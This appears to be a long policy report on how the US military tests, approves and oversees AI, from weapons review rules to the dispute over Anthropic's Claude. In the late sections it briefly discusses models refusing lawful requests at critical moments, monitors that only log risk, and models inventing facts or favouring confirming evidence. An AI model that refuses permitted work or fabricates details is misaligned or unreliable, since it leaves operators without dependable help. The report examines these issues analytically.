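The cuts to the list may matter less for AI than the systems that were never on it. The law requires the office to oversee programmes above a certain cost and others that officials designate as major. An image classifier that a unit adds to an existing drone could easily fall below that threshold. In recent years the list has had at most 266 weapons programmes of every kind, while components have reported 378 uses of AI.

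Fast-track programmes are another gap in oversight. The services can develop weapons through the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips some of the usual steps. Only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase that number. Action officers told GAO that the services might use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. This is a particular concern for AI, which changes too quickly for the normal process.

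### Can the services manage alone?

Some former officials were less worried about the cut. One, whom Defense One did not name, pointed out that the services run the tests and write the first evaluations, while the central office gives a second opinion. The official therefore thought the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but also found it burdensome. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its work had expanded over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense".

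The department's main argument is speed. Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". By this reasoning, troops are in more danger from waiting years for a weapon than from getting an imperfect one early. That may well be true of a drone that jams enemy radios, but it is less convincing for a targeting program, because civilians bear much of the risk of its mistakes and gain little from having it sooner.

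The former official's argument holds for rifles and trucks, which the services have tested for generations. AI is different because the services were still learning how to test it. The National Academies' *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) reported that the Air Force and Space Force lacked the capacity and digital infrastructure to test AI, though they were no further behind than most organisations. They may have improved since then. But Greg Zacharias, the test office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said the services "don't have the manpower" to find and spread new testing methods, work the office had done for them.

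The office also wrote the manual on testing AI. If the department wants to extend the manual to generative AI, the office will have to do the work with a smaller staff and without its former directorate for emerging technologies. The former official was more concerned that the standards would be weakened. That has not happened on paper, but the standards could fall behind the technology even if no one lowers them.

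Critics suspected another motive for the cut. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project, had at least partly prompted the cut. Zacharias made a similar suggestion: "No testers, no failures". Neither account proves what Hegseth intended, and the stated aim of saving money and time would be enough to explain the order.

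In December 2025 GAO found that the department's wider testing policies did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting feedback from users. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations. According to Warren and Norcross, the department had carried out none of them by August 2026. Most of these practices would especially help with AI, since a model that changes every month needs testers who are already involved when it changes.

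Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned about this pressure at the launch of the CNAS study, two months before Hegseth's order. He worried that competition with China would lead the military to skimp on testing, and that troops would discover in battle that their systems did not work as intended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

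Congress has tried to protect the operational test office. In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, it required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement.

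## Which safety requirements are binding, and who can waive them?

Pentagon leaders wrote most of the detailed safety requirements for military AI, and they can change or waive them without congressional approval. Federal law requires operational tests before major weapons enter full production, and it requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes or waives its policy on autonomous weapons. The main AI provisions Congress has enacted since fiscal 2024 create teams, deadlines and reports, but none sets a level of safety that a system must meet.

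### From statute to strategy

The table ranks the department's commitments by how hard they are to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | AI safety commitments at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or two-thirds of both houses | Operational tests of major weapons; notice to Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and waivers of it; a framework for assessing AI models, due in 2027 |
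| Presidential memorandum | The president, by signing another | NSPM-11, under which AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons |
| Secretary's or deputy's memorandum | The same official or a successor | The AI Ethical Principles (2020); the six Responsible AI tenets (2021); the 2026 AI strategy |
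| Strategy or plan | The office that wrote it, or anyone who fails to carry it out | The six commitments of 2018; the 2022 Pathway |

A low-ranking commitment can still have a lot of force while it is in effect. The 2026 AI strategy is a signed memorandum with orders and deadlines, and the secretary who signed it outranks the deputy who approved Directive 3000.09. A commitment also gains force when a higher-ranking document adopts it. Directive 3000.09 quotes the five AI Ethical Principles in full and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them and with the 2022 Pathway. It also cites MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard. A team building an autonomous weapon therefore has less freedom to ignore these documents than a team building maintenance software.

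Presidential memoranda can be short-lived. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024, and NSPM-11 replaced it less than 20 months later. Biden's memorandum directed the government to lead the safe development of AI, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

### Which weapons need a senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest known edition of Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type of target. An officer who fires a missile to destroy any T-90 it finds in a valley is therefore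 using an autonomous weapon.

Both kinds must go through realistic testing, whichever buying process the programme uses and whether or not the operational test office oversees it. On paper, this closes the gap left by fast-track programmes that are missing from that office's list. Only autonomous weapons need the additional senior review, and the department exempts several uses from it:

- weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
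- weapons that operators supervise and that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, as a jammer does.

These exemptions depend on what a weapon is meant to attack, not on what it might hit by mistake. The Patriot battery that shot down a Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing the pilot, was meant to stop missiles. A similar battery that fired on its own under human supervision would probably need no senior review, even though it could make the same mistake.

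The vehicle-spotting program needs no senior review either, as long as an officer selects each target. On an armed drone, it would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the testing rules would apply. The directive might not cover it on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if another aircraft fired the missile, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That change would bring the program back under the rules.

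The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, as Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 revision, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He calls the common belief that it does a myth. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The belief persists inside the department. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, a defence official cited the directive in June 2026 as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

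### What the reviewers must see

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must give approval both times.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third signature | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
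| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits | The weapon stops or asks an operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Harm to others | The design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets" | Operators can use the weapon with care and within the law of war |
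| Failure | The design makes failures rarer and less harmful | Safety measures are in place, and someone monitors changes in the surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests reflect the harm a mistake could do | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| AI Ethical Principles | The programme has plans to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
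| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

This is a good list. If the drone could attack vehicles by itself, the reviewers would have two chances to ask about ambulances, when they considered risks to non-targets and when they saw the test results. Moving the drone from the desert to a city might require another review, because approval lapses if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially.

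However, the directive sets no threshold for acceptable failure. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. A single number for every weapon would make little sense, since a stray missile does more harm than a stray jamming signal. But the department told the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI Ethical Principles with CDAO. CNAS was still asking for such measures two years later.

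The director of operational testing does not sign at either stage. That office belongs to a working group that advises the reviewers and also includes lawyers, CDAO and the Joint Staff. A weapon could therefore pass the review over the testers' objections.

### Waivers and an unknown number of reviews

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who might sign off on a weapon can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The testing rules still apply after a waiver, but compliance would then depend on the service that wanted the weapon urgently.

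Nobody outside the government knows how often the review has taken place since 2019. A spokesperson said that year that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean that no proposed weapon met the criteria or that some had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not say whether any review had happened since the 2019 statement. That September, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system".

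The low count may partly reflect how the department classifies its weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that policy alone limits some weapons capable of acting autonomously to semi-autonomous use. The directive permits this because its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers any weapon not "intended" to act alone in any mode. A commander who wanted to use the autonomous capability would need approval first. This is a real restriction, but it relies on people following orders, which system safety engineers rank as the weakest kind of safeguard.

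### The 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. In it, the Department of War (2026) says that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The strategy does not define the term or give evidence that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

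It orders CDAO to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The reasoning is that commercial models improve so quickly that the military should not rely on old ones. This may sometimes help safety, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes. But 30 days is very little time to test a model for a use in which a mistake could kill someone. Testers who staged 20 encounters a day could run 600 in that time, with no days left for security checks or installation. Even if the model made no mistakes, they could rule out an error rate of 1 in 200 but not 1 in 1,000.

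This matters more because the military plans to use AI for more than office work. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can "waive non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles upwards. Its targets are "blockers" in a list of subjects that includes test and evaluation. This could mean removing whatever holds up testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the blockers. Hegseth repeated much of the list and promised to blow up the barriers in a speech that Air University reported, but the speech did not resolve the ambiguity.

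On a literal reading, the board can waive the manual on testing AI and the system safety standard, because both are department policies, but not the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. The strategy doesn't explain how the board's power fits with Directive 3000.09, which lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. It also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

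The under secretary in charge of the board also supervises CDAO, reviews developmental test plans and must approve autonomous weapons before development. The same official therefore has to make sure that a weapon has a sound test plan and run a board meant to remove delays. Any senior manager has to balance speed and care, but the strategy orders metrics for speed, use and effect on missions and none for errors or accidents.

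### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The strategy includes a passage meant to clarify "Responsible AI", under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". It bars models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and orders CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. It also requires models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, through an "any lawful use" clause in contracts. The passage doesn't mention testing, reliability or switching off a system that misbehaves. The programme Hicks set up in 2021 was largely about engineering and oversight, so the passage redefines "Responsible AI" more than it clarifies it.

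Neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions or withdraws the five AI Ethical Principles, which remain in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 and in the manual on testing AI. In October 2026 the department agreed to GAO's recommendations about its Responsible AI staff, which suggests that it had not abolished the programme.

The principles have therefore probably lost support but kept their formal status. They could still be weakened, because the strategy orders CDAO to make "all existing AI policy guidance" agree with it. CDAO could rewrite guidance based on the principles one document at a time, without any secretary having to announce that reliability was no longer a principle. A programme manager who reads both documents would also notice that only the strategy, the newer of the two, comes with monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary.

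### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets out four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to ensure that every AI technology they adopt has four qualities.

| Quality | Definition, in brief | What it could mean for the vehicle-spotting program |
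|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It recognises ambulances in the desert where the unit plans to use it |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended conditions | It still recognises them in a city or in heavy dust |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Developers can make it treat missing an ambulance as worse than missing a troop carrier |
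| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it | The unit notices mistakes and takes the program out of service |

These are sensible engineering goals. Robustness goes further than the "reliable" principle of 2020, which covers a system only within its defined uses. But reliability means performing "as required", so it is only as demanding as the requirements. The memorandum sets no threshold for any of the four goals and has no counterpart to the audits that the "traceable" principle calls for. Neither NSPM-11 nor the public text of the January strategy uses the word "safety".

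Part of the assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but it does not show that the tool works.

#### The deadlines

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The same deadline applied to a policy for governing AI in national security systems and to a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range. News reports from the autumn do not appear to mention a new directive, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The department could have finished a revision without announcing it, although it published the 2023 edition.

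The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Both go to White House officials for review. NSPM-11 requires publication of the test methods only "where appropriate", so a lack of published methods would not prove that the agencies had missed the deadline.

#### Whether it strengthens assurance

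Two former officials who had good reason to defend the earlier safeguards were fairly relaxed about the memorandum. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that it was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasized the right things, including testing and controllability (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). Horowitz, who helped write the Biden policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change". The annual review is an improvement, since more than ten years passed between the 2012 and 2023 editions of the directive.

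Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes to the directive but not for a proper overhaul. He also warned that moving fast without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

NSPM-11 creates no office for assurance and provides no money for it. Both are fair criticisms, though the second is weaker because only Congress can appropriate money. Agencies are to give priority to research on the four qualities, and both the test range and the work to keep the lead in this field depend on "the availability of appropriations". But the president's own budget requests had already reduced the Responsible AI budget line to zero, so the lack of money in NSPM-11 fits a pattern.

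More seriously, the memorandum never mentions the Defense Department's operational test office, which wrote the department's manual on testing AI. The department's work on standard test methods runs through the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepting communications and protecting secret networks. The agency's staff are well placed to find out whether an enemy could tamper with a model, but less obviously suited to testing whether an officer under pressure will notice a mislabelled ambulance.

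### What Congress has made law

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The table lists the main provisions on safety and autonomy since fiscal 2024.

| Act | Provision | Status or deadline |
|---|---|---|
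| 2024, section 251 | Notice of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with reasons | In force |
| 2025, section 1066 | Yearly report on approved and deployed autonomous weapons | In force through 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Notice of each waiver of the directive within 30 days, with reasons and expected duration | In force |
| 2026, section 1513 | Security framework for AI, covering poisoned data and tampering | Progress update due June 2026 |
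| 2026, section 1533 | Standard framework for assessing AI models | Due June 2027; assessments due January 2028 |
| 2026, section 1534 | Task force on isolated test environments ("sandboxes") | Briefing due August 2026 |
| 2026, section 1535 | Committee to prepare for advanced AI and its risks | Report due January 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general safety requirement. A team led by CDAO must write performance standards and testing procedures, and the framework must cover "compliance with ethical principles". Some ethical principles would therefore keep a place in statute even if the department dropped the five from 2020. But Congress left the thresholds to the department, and the compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. They could easily include an office chatbot but would exclude a targeting program with 40 users, although its mistakes could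 be far worse. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful systems with few users and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess them.

The section 1535 committee has a wider remit, including technical guardrails that preserve human decision-making, but it has no staff or budget of its own. The law required the department to set it up by 1 April 2026. Three months later, no public document showed whether it existed, though the department was not required to announce it.

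The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much stronger rules for fiscal 2027. Its draft would write the senior review into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would also require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. The department would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The operational test office would have an important role in checking these weapons, despite the cuts to its staff.

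The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its policy on autonomous systems, and the House Armed Services Committee draft also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill in early December, so none of these proposals was yet binding.

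The best argument against putting such rules in law is that laws are hard to change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy would be out of date six months later. That is a good reason to keep test methods and error rates out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out who must approve a weapon or whether anyone must record its mistakes, because those rules would not need rewriting each time a company released a new model.

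## Who checks the commercial AI models the military buys?

The Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, before the military uses it in operations. This description, which comes from a lawsuit, is the fullest public account of how the department checks a commercial model. The approvals that the department itself announces mostly cover data security. They show that a service can hold sensitive documents safely, but not that the model will summarise them correctly.

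### From contract to targeting system

In July 2025 the department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for work on frontier models, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The agreements fell outside the usual federal purchasing regulations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that such deals are flexible enough to attract companies that rarely sell to the government, but risk reducing accountability and transparency.

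A model also needs security approval. The department rates cloud services by "impact level", and level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information. ChatGPT received approval for unclassified work in August 2026 after "months of security testing" (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That is much longer than the 30 days the 2026 AI strategy allows for getting a new model to users, though later versions of an approved product may be approved faster.

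An officer might ask a chatbot to summarise 40 reports about a compound and get a summary that leaves out the one report mentioning an ambulance parked inside. Level 5 approval means the service has met the department's rules for protecting the reports, but it is not evidence of whether the service will leave important details out of its summaries.

Most staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a platform that Hegseth opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In a memo, he told all service members, civilian staff and contractors to work it into their daily routine "immediately", according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The platform added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. By then it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, Fortune (2026) reports. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one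 week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure for September.

Most of this work is administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, so the typical mistake probably only wastes time. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that staff can now check one model's answer against answers from two others. This is useful, but the answers may not be independent, since companies train their models on much of the same text. The assessments that Congress has ordered for widely used AI systems should cover GenAI.mil, but they are not due until two years after it opened.

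Claude instead came to classified networks through the software company Palantir, and in February 2026 it was still the only model available there, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to help choose and rank targets in Iran, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

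A model that drafts memos could therefore be used to rank targets the next day, which requires far more evidence that it is reliable. But the department's manual on testing AI leaves out generative models, and Directive 3000.09 may not cover software that only suggests targets. Neither might apply to a language model inside Maven.

| Step | Who checks | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Contracting officials | The department got the rights, price and test terms it negotiated |
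| Security authorisation | Government security officials | The service can protect data up to a given level |
| Evaluation before operational use | The department and cloud providers, at least for Claude | The model answers realistic prompts well enough for someone to approve it |
| Use on GenAI.mil | Mostly the users | An answer looked right to the person who asked |
| Integration into a system such as Maven | The programme office and military testers | The model, the software around it and the operators work together on a stated task |

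### What the evaluators do

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the third step in the table. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real uses, then compare its answers with people's answers and a baseline from other models. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work and cannot see the department's prompts, but it responds to feedback. This description comes from Anthropic's evidence, but the government did not dispute it.

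This is a sensible way to test a language model, and it goes well beyond checking for leaks. But the order doesn't give a pass mark, the number of prompts or a list of tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone tested Claude on ranking targets or only on writing summaries.

Testers have to start again with each version of a model. Once the military installs a Claude model, that model stays fixed, and Anthropic can improve on it only by training a replacement. It can still perform worse if its job changes.

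When the department needed a replacement for Claude, it asked 25 "power users" which of the rival models they favoured, according to a senior defence official cited in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Experienced users notice clumsy answers and slow software, but they are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out a report, because they asked for the summary so they wouldn't have to read the reports.

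In a more thorough test by CDAO, which the department announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried to expose faults in three language models. They tested two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported more than 800 potential weaknesses and biases. CDAO planned to turn the results into test sets for judging future products. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts the participants tried, because 800 weaknesses in 1,000 prompts would be far worse than 800 in 100,000. CDAO's toolkit for generative AI is guidance for project teams, and no model has to pass it.

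The Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 the centre set up a task force on AI and national security that included the Defense Department. GAO says the centre intends to run security evaluations with other agencies and companies, and to develop methods that others can use. This could save the military from repeating general tests of each model, but the military would still have to test whether a model helps an officer under pressure.

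A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the department should score a model statistically on a particular mission and approve it for that use alone, instead of giving it a blanket "safe for government" seal. This would make the limits of the evidence clear to users, but it would be slow because each new use would need its own test set and approval.

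### The limits Anthropic wanted

The dispute that produced the court record began over two uses of Claude that Anthropic's terms barred, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic let military customers use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. The limits existed only in the contract, and the district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

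In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but those two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy required the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees CDAO. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

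At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the clause. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court thought these threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that it was essential to it.

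Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model could degrade, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's demand for limits stricter than the law, its criticism in the press, and a report that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic told the department it had no objection to that use.

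### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the district court in San Francisco, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had not rebutted evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

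On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude's continued use a national-security risk.

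The rulings concern different statutes, but the judges also disagreed about how much to defer to the secretary. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings before. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

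### Ethics and safety in the quarrel

One way to separate the two parts of the dispute is to ask whether a better model would remove the objection. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is largely about safety. It said Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given what a mistake would cost, so the objection should weaken as models improve. Its objection to mass surveillance is mostly ethical. A more capable model would be better at watching Americans, which would make the problem worse. (There is a smaller safety concern here too, since Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.)

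The department's case is also partly about authority and partly about safety, and its argument about authority is strong. Elected officials and the commanders under them, unlike a software company, answer for the use of force. Officials told Axios that arguing with a supplier over individual uses was unworkable. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, this would be a poor arrangement for an officer with less than a minute to decide. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations.

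*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the designation on similar grounds. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but thinks the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work.

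The department's safety argument is that a model might refuse an order at the worst moment. Refusals do happen. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, had prompts refused because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The monitor in the version for national security customers could only record risk scores, not intervene, but developers can also train a model itself to refuse. Evaluators can test for this fault as they would for any other, by giving the model thousands of realistic military requests and counting the refusals.

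Anthropic's safety argument has force because developers see a model fail in ways that a customer may not think to test. But Anthropic knew little about the military's missions because it could not see the prompts, and the department knew little about Claude. Lewis had recommended in 2019 that the military learn about the technology from industry and work out the risks of its missions itself, which would require the two sides to share test results. The court's account of the negotiations between Anthropic and the department includes no error rate from either side.

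The words "any lawful use" establish who decides how a model is used, but they provide no evidence about how well it works. An officer who relies on a model's faulty summary and kills the people in an ambulance may have acted lawfully at every step. A contract can give the department full authority over a model and still require the supplier to disclose known faults, which the department could then ask its own testers to check.

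OpenAI's deal suggests the principles may not have been the main obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks as the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and for "human responsibility for the use of force". Responsibility is a looser term than approval, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Amodei told staff the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

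### From one vendor to eight

On 1 May 2026 the department cleared more companies to put AI on its classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry write that the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, and that the department did not add evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity to match.

The first half of the claim is roughly right. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counts seven new agreements, while DefenseScoop counts eight companies, and neither count includes Anthropic. An agreement does not mean a company's model is already in use. The department had a good reason to want more suppliers, because a military that depends on one model has a safety problem if that model fails. In March, its own AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude, according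 to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The second half is harder to prove, because Kane and Chaudhry do not count the evaluators before and after the expansion. The public evidence mostly supports them. Most of CDAO's Responsible AI posts were empty in February, as Oliverio reported, and the operational test office had shrunk by about half. But CDAO's Alpha-1 programme was paying for test tools, some evaluation teams may be classified, and the staffing figures date from before May. The claim is probably true, but a list of evaluators and the models they had tested could refute it.

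The total work need not rise eightfold, because evaluators can use the same reports and marking guide for all eight models. Only the checking must be repeated for each one. Suppose evaluators want to be 95 per cent confident that a model leaves something vital out of no more than one summary in 100. They need to check about 300 summaries and find no such omission. If a person takes an hour to check each summary against the original reports, one model takes 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, and eight models take 60 weeks. A team of 15 could finish in four weeks, just inside the 30-day target, if it had no other work and tested the models on only this task.

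Test results for one task may not apply to another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and invented details about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models may do much better. Paul Scharre warns in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that a model may also select the information that confirms what an analyst already believes. A test of factual questions would miss this, because each fact the model selects could be correct.

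Neither article argues for slower adoption. Scharre blames the military's delays on bureaucracy and slow purchasing rather than worries about ethics, and says that assurance has to catch up. Kane and Chaudhry think the department was right to remove many of its old rules, but they warn that operators will avoid a model if nobody has identified its faults, which would defeat the purpose of fielding it quickly.

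The department also has no reliable way to learn from one purchase before making the next. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, GAO examined 13 AI purchases, four of them by the Defense Department, and found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from such purchases or had policies requiring it. A team that had found a good way to write a testing requirement, or had forgotten to secure the rights to its data, had no routine way to tell the next team. The 13 cases do not represent all federal purchases, but GAO's finding about the policies does not depend on the sample.

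Officials at every agency GAO interviewed also said they had trouble getting access to experts, such as data scientists, whom they needed to write requirements and judge suppliers' proposals. Even the team buying Maven, one of the Defense Department's most experienced AI programmes, held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. GAO recommended in April 2026 that the department require its officials to collect these lessons, and the department agreed. The department signed the new agreements for classified networks less than three weeks later.

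## Has the military used AI to prevent civilian deaths and friendly fire?

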